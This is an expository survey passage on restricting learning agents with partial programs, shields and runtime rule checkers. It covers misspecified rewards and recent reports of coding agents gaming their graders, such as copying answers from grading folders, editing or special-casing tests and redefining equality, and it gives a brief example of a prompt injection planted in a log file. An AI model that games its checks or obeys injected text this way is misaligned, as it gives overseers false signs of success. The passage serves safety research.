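The description doesn't specify whether there is any bubble wrap, so the property is not valid for any number of moves. A designer who cares more about the vase than the shelf could have the robot look for bubble wrap first and leave the box alone if it finds none. "The vase never breaks" would then hold for every completion.

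Verification requires that the rules not depend on each other in a circle. This example meets that requirement because what breaks in a fall depends on what the box contains, but what it contains doesn't depend on what is broken. Action sequences of any length therefore have only a finite number of kinds of effect. This reduces an infinite decision process to a finite one that standard verification software can check. The finite process has four states if there is bubble wrap and five if there isn't.

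Requiring a property to hold for every policy makes sense for prohibitions but is often too strict for goals. If the warehouse robot were also allowed to wait, one policy would be to wait forever, so the guaranteed probability of success would be zero. For a goal, a designer may only need to know that the best completion achieves it.

One can also verify the policy an agent has learned. The dissertation *Programmatic reinforcement learning* studies learners whose policy is a readable program instead of a neural network. Such a policy is easier to verify, and the agent can provably maintain an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and every step preserves. Being outside the stairwell is an invariant of the hallway program. A program that would be unsafe with other choices can still pass a check of one learned policy. But the check covers only that policy, so it has to be repeated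 whenever learning changes the policy.

### Restrictions from a planner

In *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) let a planner produce the restrictions. In their method, DARLING, the planner uses a simplified model without probabilities or costs. It finds all plans up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one and discards those with superfluous steps. The learner may then take any action that one of the remaining plans prescribes for the current state.

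In a grid of 400 cells, this left 53 cells within reach and cut the number of available actions from 1,526 to 106. Over the first five episodes, the restricted learner averaged a reward of about −100, compared with about −2,250 for an unrestricted one. Leonetti and colleagues also ran DARLING on a real office robot for ten days. One task was to find a man who was often out or had his door closed. A robot that only planned kept waiting at the door until time ran out, and failed in most episodes. The DARLING robot learned to visit a colleague who was reliably in his office and ask him.

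The method that limits a learner to mixtures of a planner's plans was designed for efficient learning, not to prove safety. The planner accepts constraints on plans, so a designer could exclude every plan that enters a stairwell. Any mixture of the remaining plans would avoid the stairwell, as long as the model is right. A rule about a whole route, such as "pass the stairwell at most once", is less secure because each plan might obey it while the learner breaks it by switching between plans at a cell they share.

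Two other features of DARLING would be a problem for a safety argument. When the robot reaches a state that no plan covers, the system makes new plans and adds their actions to the permitted ones. The restrictions therefore loosen just when the model has proved wrong, and a check of the original set doesn't cover the new actions. The model is also deliberately optimistic. For example, it treats doors as open unless the robot has information to the contrary. This keeps promising routes available to the learner, but a safety check has to use the worst case for anything uncertain.

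### Shields

A *shield* restricts an agent from the outside. It monitors the agent's actions and, according to *RECREG* (2026), replaces any that could lead to a safety violation with a safe alternative. If a learner in the hallway tried to move right from lower 2, a shield would make it move left, whereas the partial program doesn't offer "right" there. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert a shield that replaces choices into one that presents only allowed choices, and the reverse, so both approaches can enforce the same restrictions.

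A shield works with any agent, including one already trained, and its designer needs to model only the dangers. A partial program can also order steps and carry out routine ones itself. A shield that replaces actions can confuse learning. If the learner credits the outcome to the move it proposed, its table will show that "right" in lower 2 leads to the left. If a shield stops working, the agent continues without restrictions, but an agent whose partial program stops has no other source of actions.

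For "never" properties, a shield can be safe without blocking any policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is not always possible if the property tolerates some probability of disaster. In their proof, the agent has an equal chance of reaching either of two places, each of which offers a harmless action and a disastrous one. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%, so a policy exceeds it only if it would take the disastrous action in both places. The shield can respond only to the place the agent has reached, so it can't tell such a policy from one that would take the disastrous action only there. It therefore has to forbid the disastrous action in at least one place, which also blocks an acceptable policy. The designer of a partial program has the same problem and must decide in advance where the agent may take risks.

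Many shields limit the risk of each step instead, which doesn't limit the total. In another example from Heck and colleagues, the agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end, and at each of two earlier steps it can choose an action that adds a further 10% risk. A shield that permits one of these actions permits both, so the total risk can reach 27.1%. Their method starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds choices from records of the agent's behavior, one at a time, as long as the worst-case total stays within the limit.

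Software now automates much of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. A single command generates the model from the simulator, and the software computes the shield once, before training. The model matches the simulator as closely as it can, but it represents a real building only as accurately as the simulator does.

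### When the agent breaks out of its program

The safety argument relies on the interpreter that runs the program, not on the learner. If a fault makes the interpreter return to the wrong subroutine or accept an option the program doesn't list, a proof about the program no longer applies to the agent. This risk is easier to control than the risk of a bad policy. The interpreter doesn't change during training and many programs can share it, so careful testing is worthwhile. It can rule out unlisted options by checking each choice against the program's list before acting.

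Some agents are designed to depart from their programs to improve performance or save time, which makes the first premise false. Parr's improved agent jumps between machine states whenever it expects that to increase reward, so a property of every HAM completion may not hold for it. The original DTGolog could carry out "intercept the ball" after the condition for intercepting had become false.

Late interrupts are harder to notice. Suppose a robot needs 10% of its battery to reach the charger, and its program aborts the current activity when the charge drops below 12%. If the interpreter checks the battery only between actions, and an action can use up to 4%, the robot may start an action at 12% and finish it at 8%, too little to reach the charger. A threshold of 14% would be enough. A check of the program would find this mistake only if its model included the delay between the charge dropping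 below the threshold and the interrupt taking effect.

### When the model is wrong

A "never" property depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If the robot in the hallway slips 30% of the time instead of 20%, the moves that were safe to offer are still safe. But if the designer assumed that moves always work, one wet patch can invalidate the guarantee. Testing can't rule out slips. After 1,000 moves without one, a slip probability of 0.3% is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% confidence level, and a robot with that probability would very likely slip during the next 1,000 moves.

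The taxi's guarantee has a similar gap, because it assumes that every pickup at the right place works. If Ann walks away at the last moment, the program still goes on to `deliver` with nobody on board. Errors in perception can also break a guarantee. Moving right is safe in lower 1 but not in lower 2, so a robot that misjudges its position by one cell may fall even though its program is correct.

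When a property does depend on probabilities, the designer can allow for errors in them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses data to calculate a range for each transition probability that matters for safety. The shield assumes that a second opponent picks the worst values in these ranges. If each sideways slip in the hallway has a probability between 6% and 16%, the guaranteed limit for one crossing rises from 11% to 0.16/0.84 ≈ 19%. The shield permits every policy that is safe under these assumptions, so it becomes less restrictive as more data narrows the ranges. In the paper's experiments, shields based on single best estimates could violate the safety requirement.

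Their guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, since the true probabilities may lie outside the ranges. It also requires data on how the robot slips, which must come from earlier runs or a simulator before the shield can protect the robot.

Other methods learn about the dangers while the agent acts. *RECREG* either estimates the transition probabilities or learns each action's risk directly, and it trains a backup policy to take over when necessary. *ProSh* (2025) also relies on a learned estimate of risk. Its safety guarantee is only as good as that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Risk estimates are usually least accurate early in training, when the agent also explores most, and *ProSh* proposes, as future work, a safety margin that adapts to their accuracy. A partial program with a verified property needs no such margin for learning errors,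 but its designer has to know the dangers before training starts.

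## Wrong rewards inside a restricted set of behaviors

If the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, the highest-reward completion of a partial program may be one nobody wanted, and a better learner will only find it sooner.

### The robot in the mail room

The Deliver-Patrol robot, which learned to wait for mail instead of patrolling, is an example. Late deliveries were penalized, and a patrolling robot may be far from the mail room when a letter arrives, so waiting there was best under these rewards. The program contained no instruction to wait, but it left the routes and the order of the places open, so the robot could wait by never finishing a trip. When the patrol routine called for a trip to place A, for instance, the robot stayed in the mail room. It lost no reward by doing so, because the interrupt for new mail also works during an unfinished trip. Andre and Russell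 call this "retargeting" the navigation routine.

After they banned loitering, the robot learned a policy that they describe as suboptimal. It is suboptimal under the reward function, but the mistake could be in either the ban or the reward function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of delay loses 1 point and that patrolling delays each letter by 12 steps on average but earns 4 points of extra reward. Waiting is then better by 8 points per letter. If the office has no other use for patrols, the robot has found a better plan than its designers did, and the ban loses 8 points per letter. But if patrols also deter thieves, and this is worth another 20 points per letter, the reward function is missing a term, and waiting is worse by 12. The robot learns to wait in both cases, so its behavior doesn't show which is the case, and somebody has to decide what the patrols are for.

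Andre and Russell use the case to contrast two ways of constraining behavior. In the first, the designer specifies only structure, meaning the steps and options, and the learner may use them for any purpose that increases its reward. In the second, the designer also gives each routine a subgoal, so that a routine called "go to A" has to go to A. They write that using structure alone may leave the agent more flexible, but that the results may be "surprising". Subgoals can fail too, because each one is a small reward function that the designer can get wrong. In Dietterich's maze, for example, the quickest way to reach an intersection was to step back into the last one.

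They also suggest a "natural debugging cycle", in which the designer looks at what the agent has learned and adjusts the program. This worked for loitering, which is easy to notice. But the revision didn't change the reward, which still favored staying close to the mail room. If the program leaves the order of visits open, the robot might go back and forth between the two nearest places and neglect the others. A designer who checks only that the robot is moving would miss this.

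### A cleaner that makes its own dirt

The effects of the program and the reward are easier to separate in an invented example. A cleaning robot earns 1 point for every unit of dirt it collects. The room contains one pile of 10 units, which the robot can vacuum up in one step. The robot's bin holds 10 units, and the robot can empty it anywhere, also in one step.

The owner wants the robot to collect the pile once and stop, which earns 10 points. A robot that maximizes reward will instead keep dumping the pile on the floor and collecting it again. It can collect the pile 50 times in 100 steps, for 500 points.

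The owner could rule this out with a partial program:

```
repeat:
    if the bin is full:
        drive to the dock
        empty the bin
    else:
        choose: vacuum, move one cell, or wait     <- open
```

If the dock has a sealed container, no completion earns more than 10 points. But suppose the dock is a corner of the room, five steps from the pile, and the robot can vacuum the floor there. The program then allows the robot to collect the pile, drive to the corner, and repeatedly empty the bin and vacuum the dirt up again. Even with the time spent driving, it collects 10 units 48 times in 100 steps and earns 480 points.

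The owner can forbid vacuuming at the dock, but the robot may then discover that knocking over a flowerpot produces fresh dirt. To rule out every such exploit in the program, the owner has to know all the ways dirt can reach the floor. Correcting the reward can be simpler. If the robot loses 1 point for every unit of dirt it puts on the floor, dumping dirt and collecting it again earns nothing, wherever it happens. However, this requires a sensor that detects spills, including soil from the flowerpot.

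### The price of restriction

The *price of restriction* is the reward that an agent gives up because of its program. If $V_R(\pi)$ is the expected total of the written reward $R$ under policy $\pi$, and $\Pi_P$ is the set of policies that program $P$ allows, then

$$\text{price} = \max_{\pi} V_R(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_P} V_R(\pi).$$

When the reward is right, the price is a real loss. A mail robot that can't combine two deliveries into one trip wastes time that somebody would have liked to save. When the reward is wrong, the price also includes points that nobody wanted the agent to earn. For the cleaner, the numbers are:

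| Program | Best reward in 100 steps | Price | Average dirt on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | about 5 |
| Empty the bin only at a dock with an open floor | 480 | 20 | about 5 |
| Empty the bin only at a sealed dock | 10 | 490 | 0 |
| Never vacuum | 0 | 500 | 10 |

An owner who trusts the reward would conclude that the sealed dock wastes 98% of the robot's potential, and might remove the restriction that makes the robot useful. A large loss of reward doesn't reliably show that a program blocks an exploit, because the program that never vacuums loses the most reward and leaves the room dirtiest. A small loss doesn't show that a program is safe either, since the robot at the open dock loses only 20 points. A designer who may have misjudged the reward has to check something else, such as how clean the floor is.

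The sealed dock also shows that a reward can be wrong in general and still be good enough for a restricted agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) calls a written reward and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another raises the written reward and lowers the true one. Suppose the cleaner can do nothing, clean once, or keep dumping and re-collecting. Switching from the second policy to the third raises the written reward from 10 to 500 and makes the floor dirtier, so the rewards are hackable on this set. Without the dumping policy, both rewards are higher for cleaning than for doing nothing, so they are no longer hackable.

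Skalse and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary. Suppose the set contains an *open set* of policies, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the open set's surroundings alike or if one of them is indifferent among all the policies. The reason is that the value of a policy is a weighted sum,

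$$V_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which small changes to these visit counts raise its value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and within an open set the agent is free to make that change.

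With finitely many policies, small changes may not be available, and for any true reward there is a different written reward that is nontrivial and can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result is encouraging for partial programs, because a HAM in a finite environment has finitely many completions if it makes each choice without randomness. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer has written it. The cleaner, for example, can exploit its reward without making any random choices.

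The same paper considers agents that exploit errors in their model of the environment. It proves a similar impossibility result for large sets of policies, but there is no matching guarantee for finite sets. This matters for a planner like DTGolog's because a wrong probability can lead to a bad plan as easily as a wrong reward can.

### One program, four drivers

In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) made the division between program and reward a design principle by proposing to encode an agent's legal alternatives separately from its preferences among them. Plans written in their language, Icarus, fit the definition of a partial program, although they did not use the term. An Icarus plan specifies when each skill applies and can list several ways to carry it out, and the agent learns which of these has the highest expected reward.

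In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio describe an experiment with a simulated car on a three-lane loop with several hundred other vehicles. At every time step, the car's program checks a fixed list of conditions in order. If a collision is imminent, it brakes. If there is a slower car ahead, it may change lanes to either side, slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up. Otherwise it adjusts to its target speed, then considers faster cars behind.

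The researchers trained this one program with four different reward functions. The "airport driver" lost points for deviating from its target speed, and the "safe driver" for getting too close to the cars ahead or behind. The "goldfish driver", which had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, lost points for every change of speed or lane. The "reckless driver" earned points for near misses. The four reward functions produced clearly different styles of driving. The safe driver kept the longest distance from the car ahead and strayed furthest from its target speed.

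The reckless driver could not run into the car in front because the braking rule always came first. The rule prevents one kind of accident, but the reward still influences everything the program leaves open, including how often the car cuts in front of faster ones. Shapiro and Gervasio therefore go too far when they conclude that the design frees them to write reward functions without constraint. The rule also works perfectly only because the simulator's emergency brake slows the car instantly, which no real brake does.

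Even a well-meant reward had a side effect in this experiment. The goldfish driver followed the car ahead more closely than any other driver, because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on slower traffic. A passenger with a fishbowl would presumably prefer more distance to reduce the risk of a hard stop, which is especially bad for the fish.

Another of their experiments compared this program with one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The structured program had 24 combinations of situation and action to learn about, and the unrestricted one had more than 20,000. Shapiro and his colleagues expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with less reward. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 steps. The best restricted policy can't earn more reward than the best unrestricted one, but the unrestricted agent was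 still far from its best policy. An unrestricted agent may likewise seem harmless only because it hasn't learned enough to find an exploit.

### Aligning the reward with the user

If a program doesn't make a wrong reward harmless, the designer still has to get the reward right. Shapiro's proposal for doing this starts from the fact that people and machines perceive the world in different terms. For example, the cleaning robot's owner cares about the floor, but the robot may sense only what enters its bin.

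Shapiro distinguishes two conditions. *Structural alignment* means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in the agent's reward. *Functional alignment* means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. Once the first condition holds, the designer can obtain the second by asking the user to assess situations. If $x$ is a situation as the agent perceives it and $y$ is the corresponding situation as the user sees it, the designer sets

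$$R(x) = E[\,U(y) \mid x\,],$$

where $U$ is the user's utility. Shapiro and Gervasio call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent does everything it can for the user, and the user knows this before the agent has learned anything.

The cleaner without a program fails the first condition. Its reward counts only the dirt it collects, even though it can also dump dirt on the floor. An owner who assigns 10 points to collecting 10 units is thinking of dirt that was on the floor to begin with. Once the robot starts dumping, the sensor reading no longer measures only that dirt.

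With a sealed dock and no flowerpots, the robot can affect the floor only by removing dirt. The amount it has collected then determines how much is left, so the first condition holds without any change to the reward or the sensors. A program can therefore satisfy the proof's assumptions by removing the actions that affect the user in ways the agent's reward doesn't count.

Shapiro proved that structural alignment is always achievable, because in the extreme case $x$ can include everything the agent observes and does. However, with 20 yes-or-no features, the user might have to assess about a million situations, unless a few well-chosen features can stand in for the rest. The user also has to know what the agent's perceptions imply about the things it can't perceive, and give answers that reflect what the user really wants. The guarantee covers only what the agent is able to do, so an aligned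 agent with a bad program may still serve its user badly.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned to let passengers correct the car instead, with remarks such as "Slow down!" or "Go around that guy!". Each correction would change the learned preferences but not the program. They predicted that the corrections would become rarer and then level off at a rate that reflects the best policy the program allows. For example, the car will never speed up behind a slower vehicle, however often a passenger asks. The remaining corrections would be a more useful measure of a restriction's harm than lost reward, since they come from the user's own judgment.

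An agent may not need perfectly aligned values for us to delegate decisions to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on how far the agent's values differ from one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and its *reach*, meaning the acts available to it. A partial program reduces an agent's reach. This could make it acceptable to delegate to an agent with somewhat wrong values, but it could also make a well-aligned agent too limited to be worth using.

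### Evidence from coding agents

Much of the recent evidence on limiting an agent's actions comes from language models that write software. These agents don't run partial programs in the sense of HAMs or ALisp, but their developers restrict which files they can read or change and whether they can use the internet. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task.

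*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the finished answers in a folder that belonged to the grading software and copied them in two steps. With that folder removed, it did the task as intended.

Across all models and tasks, four such measures together reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only part of the reduction in exploits came from limiting actions. Restricting access to files reduced exploits by 36.9% on its own, which would bring the rate down to about 4.1%. Some of the other measures, such as verifying each step of the work, improved the scoring itself.

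Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. So a restriction that seems sufficient on easy tasks may leave open shortcuts that agents are drawn to only when the honest solution takes more steps.

Agents can also switch to exploits that a restriction doesn't cover. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on normal tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and stopped the models from editing them. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Models could still write code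 that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison returns true. GPT-5 used both methods as well as editing tests.

Developers often learn which actions to block only by watching agents misuse them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied finished solutions from a project's version history, leftover build files and a second copy of the source code. Its developers removed all three and protected the test files. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), many kinds of exploit were first discovered in the agents' own runs rather than in code review. That supports Andre and Russell's advice to inspect what an agent has learned. The same report describes a drawback of restriction: removing internet access stops an agent from looking up the answer but also makes it less capable.

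*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes rules that intercept forbidden operations during training, based on exploits its developers had already observed. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had a separate "hack agent" search each training environment for exploits, rather than waiting for the learner to find them. They tightened the restrictions and repeated the search until the agent found nothing. It discovered many exploits that had not come up in training. This automates the inspection step of the debugging cycle and is much more thorough than looking at a few runs. However, it doesn't check every completion, so a more capable learner might find an exploit the hack agent missed.

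The cycle may also go on indefinitely. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models to propose profitable strategies in 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes. A simulator translated each strategy into actions from a fixed list and scored the outcome. Whenever a model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. Nobody asked the models to look for loopholes, but in the systems based on real regulations they rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that institutions had later closed.

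In one case, a traveler finds that a flight continuing past their destination is cheaper than one that ends there, as sometimes happens. The traveler can book the longer flight, take only hand luggage and leave at the stopover. Each step is harmless alone, and a list of permitted actions that includes every step also permits the combination. Raising the penalties in the scoring by a factor of up to 20 made the models find their first loophole later but hardly changed how many they found.

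In five environments, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores leveled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many new rules addressed only the part of a strategy that showed up in the score and left the underlying mechanism intact, so the models rephrased the strategy to comply. The rules were sentences that another language model interpreted, which makes them easier to get around than a missing option in a partial program. But a designer who forbids dumping at one spot after another, without ever rewarding a clean floor, could run into the same problem.

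Giving the agent another option sometimes reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and report that a task was faulty, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The designer of a partial program could add such an option to every choice point. An agent trained to maximize reward would use it only if reporting a fault earned at least as much reward as the exploit. If reporting also earned more than honest work, the agent would learn to report faults that don't exist.

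## Choice points filled by neural networks and language models

At a choice point in an ALisp taxi program, the agent must pick one of four directions. A language model at the same choice point returns text, which may name a direction, express uncertainty or contain a new program. Whether the partial program still restricts the agent depends on how the surrounding code handles that text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the *harness*, which builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls tools for it. A harness can be a strict partial program or a bare loop that carries out any action the model outputs.

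### One workflow written twice

Take an invented agent that keeps a server's disk from filling up. In the first version, the model picks one of three procedures that the designer has written:

```
repeat at most 3 times, while the disk is over 90% full:
    choose: delete_temp_files, compress_old_logs,
            or page_engineer                        <- open
    run the chosen procedure
```

In the second version, the model writes the command itself:

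```
repeat at most 3 times, while the disk is over 90% full:
    command = any text the model writes             <- open
    run command
```

Suppose the customer database is in a folder that none of the three procedures touches. Then no completion of the first program deletes the database, however bad the model is, and a designer can establish this by reading the three procedures. An attacker might plant a line in a log file instructing the model to wipe the disk, but the model can still only pick a bad option from the list. The program also has to handle answers that aren't on the list, for example by paging the engineer. The designer can't prove that the disk ever gets emptier, since the model may compress the same logs three times.

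For the second program, almost no guarantee of the form "the program never does X" holds. A worst-case check takes the maximum risk over all options, and here the options include every command anyone could write, including one that deletes the database. The three-round limit bounds how many commands the program runs, but one command can start a process that keeps working after the loop has ended, or edit the file that contains the loop.

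The database may still be safe if the commands run under an account that has no permission to change it. The operating system provides that guarantee, which would hold even without the program. A designer could also test the model 10,000 times and find that it never touches the database, but that result would apply only to that model on those inputs. The next version of the model would need a new test.

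Naming the procedures the model can call isn't enough to get the first kind of guarantee. If one of them is `delete(path)` and the model fills in the path, it can still delete the database. If the procedure is instead `delete_temp_files(days)`, and `days` must be a whole number from 30 to 365, the designer can check every case. ALisp also left arguments open, but the taxi had to choose its passenger from a list of people waiting.

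### Trained choices from a fixed list

A check of the program still holds when a neural network picks from a fixed list, because the check covers every option. But using a network removes the convergence guarantee, which requires a separate table entry for each situation.

Google's SmartChoices puts such networks into ordinary software. An engineer specifies the information available at a decision, the permitted options and the feedback that will arrive later (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023, *SmartChoices*). A network learns to predict the feedback for each option, and the system uses these predictions to choose. The engineer must also name a default option, which the software uses until a trained network is ready and whenever it detects an error in the network's calculations.

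A flight search service used SmartChoices to decide how many parallel threads to give each query. Average waiting time fell by 25% without significantly more computation. In a large video cache, learned decisions about what to discard cut the share of requested data missing from the cache by 9.1% at peak times. Both results come from software in daily use, whereas the Berkeley languages and DTGolog have no such results.

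The learning problem is simpler than theirs. SmartChoices treats each decision as a *contextual bandit*, so it learns from the feedback on that decision and ignores the effect on later ones. That is reasonable for thread counts, but a taxi that learned this way would take the passenger with the best fare regardless of where the trip ends. SmartChoices can also keep an average cost below a limit, but it may exceed the limit while it learns the costs. Golovin and colleagues say that it isn't meant for single decisions with high stakes, such as choosing a medical treatment.

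*Smart Choices and the Selection Monad* (2020), a theoretical study of languages with choices and rewards, lists DTGolog as related work. One difference it mentions is that SmartChoices adds choices to mainstream languages. This probably helped adoption, since an engineer needs fewer than ten extra lines of code and no logic.

### Searching over what a model writes

In *EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025), a program controls the workflow but doesn't restrict what the language model writes at the choice points. The programmer writes the workflow in Python, puts the statement `branchpoint()` before each unreliable step, usually a call to a language model, and records a score after it. At a branch point, EnCompass saves the program's position and variables. It can later return to a copy of that state and call the model again, which may give a different answer. A search algorithm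 chooses which saved states to continue from, and no part of the system is trained.

Li and colleagues point out that older languages with nondeterministic choice pick from a given set. EnCompass can only draw samples from the model, so it has no way to check whether the samples include all the options or the best one.

The position of the branch points affects how often a program succeeds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task has four steps, the model gets each right with probability 0.7, and a reliable test detects errors. A single run succeeds 24% of the time. With 16 model calls, running the whole task four times and keeping the best result succeeds 67% of the time, while trying each step four times before going on succeeds 97% of the time.

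The main experiment used an agent that translates Java programs into Python, with branch points before its five model calls. The best method was *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial translations at once, although its lead over the runner-up could have been due to chance. Adding it took 75 new lines of code, compared with 423 in plain Python. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports an accuracy gain of 15% to 40% on several repositories.

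"Accuracy" here means that the Java and Python versions gave the same outputs on test inputs. The language model wrote the script that generated those inputs and the code that ran both versions, so the score depends on the quality of the model's tests. A more thorough search would also be more likely to find wrong translations that happen to pass those tests.

Search also requires steps that can be undone. The translation agent only changes files, and Li and colleagues used version control to keep the branches separate. An agent that has sent an email can't undo that step. DTGolog doesn't have this problem because it searches in a model of the world before the robot moves.

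In *Oracular Programming*, Laurent and Platzer (2025) also write programs with choice points that language models resolve at run time. The programmer supplies examples of good and bad decisions for the model to generalize from, and a separate component controls the search. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) had already described searching a nondeterministic program with a learned guide, where the best run is the one that collects the most reward.

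Oracular programming gives a designer who wants guarantees the contract, a test that an answer must pass or the branch fails. In one example, the model writes a program for a given specification, then a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker examines the proof. The model may write anything at both points, but the workflow returns a program only if its proof passes the check, so it may return nothing. If the checker is sound, any program returned by any completion of the workflow meets the specification.

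This only works if nothing harmful can happen before the check. In the same example, an earlier step runs the candidate program on tests before anyone has proved anything about it, so that step needs the same kind of restricted account as the disk agent. A contract on results would hardly help the disk agent, because a test would show that the database is missing only after the harm was done.

### Fixed workflows that call a model

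Many current agents follow a state machine and simply sample the model's answer in each state, without training or search. *DART* (2026) defines such an agent by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and an explicit relation

$$\delta \subseteq S \times A \times S$$

of legal transitions (plus a memory and a record of past steps). This is close to a HAM, with the model in place of the learned Q-values.

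*MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, drafts a plan and can't start executing it until an engineer approves it, whatever the model writes. For each step, the agent generates modeling operations and moves to a verification state. If the check fails, it revises the operations and verifies them again. But within each state the model reasons and calls tools freely, and the state diagram doesn't specify what those tools do. If a tool can change something important in the generation state, verification comes too late to prevent it.

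*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses a planner to make the decisions that a designer can list and a language model to handle the rest. The main test is a simulated telephone company whose customers have faulty phone settings. The method estimates from past cases how common each fault is and how many turns of conversation each check takes, then computes a good order for the checks. A controller sends the corresponding messages and calls the language model only when the situation doesn't determine what to send, for example when a customer asks where to find a setting.

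These are results for 114 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Model with the planned checks in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| The same, plus the wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| Controller carries out the plan, model fills the gaps | 102 | 4.9 |
| The same, with the checks in random order | 97 | 6.5 |
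| Controller without any model | 90 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the program's structure, and little from optimizing the order of the checks. A random order did almost as well as the computed one, and the order in the company's troubleshooting guide did slightly better, with 103 tasks. The small model's usual mistake was to transfer the customer to a human before trying all the checks, and any program that requires finishing them prevents that.

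The table also shows that instructions in a prompt constrain an agent less than a program does. In another of their experiments, the controller could only suggest when a coding agent should stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

Even this controller doesn't enforce every constraint strictly. If the model writes a hand-off message too early, the controller blocks it and prompts the model again. It does this at most three times per conversation, then lets the hand-off through. It is therefore very likely, but not guaranteed in every completion, that all checks are done before a customer reaches a human. The claim of optimality holds only for the estimated probabilities and the chosen description of the situation. Language models also played the customers, and they may be easier to predict than real customers.

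The approach helped little when the agent had to fix bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. Only 15 to 22% of the agent's turns were decisions that the controller could have made, because most of the work is writing code. The agent succeeded in 19 of 63 runs with the controller and 14 without it, which isn't a significant difference. It also succeeded in 19 runs with a simple rule that stopped it at its first passing test.

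### Rules checked at run time

A designer can let the model choose each action and have the system check it before it happens, as a shield does, instead of writing the whole workflow. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing these checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, to carry out a fixed action, or to have the language model reconsider. The last is much weaker because it returns the decision to the model that the rule was supposed to restrict.

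In tests with hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous task given to a simulated household robot. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rule for pouring liquids is good because it lists what the robot may pour onto, such as houseplants, and blocks everything else. Rules for code are harder to write this way. A check for the delete command `rm` would miss a program that deletes files with a different function.

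AgentSpec's conditions apply to the current situation and action, but many policies concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such policies. One of its rules requires a customer service agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier ones, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether they are compatible. If they aren't, the model has to propose something else. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message and no call takes place.

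With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. Task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On open models, average compliance was 38% without any rules, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The 100% is relative to the rules as written. Company policy in the test allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule, as printed, accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so it would allow a refund to someone else's card, though the refund tool may check whose card it is.

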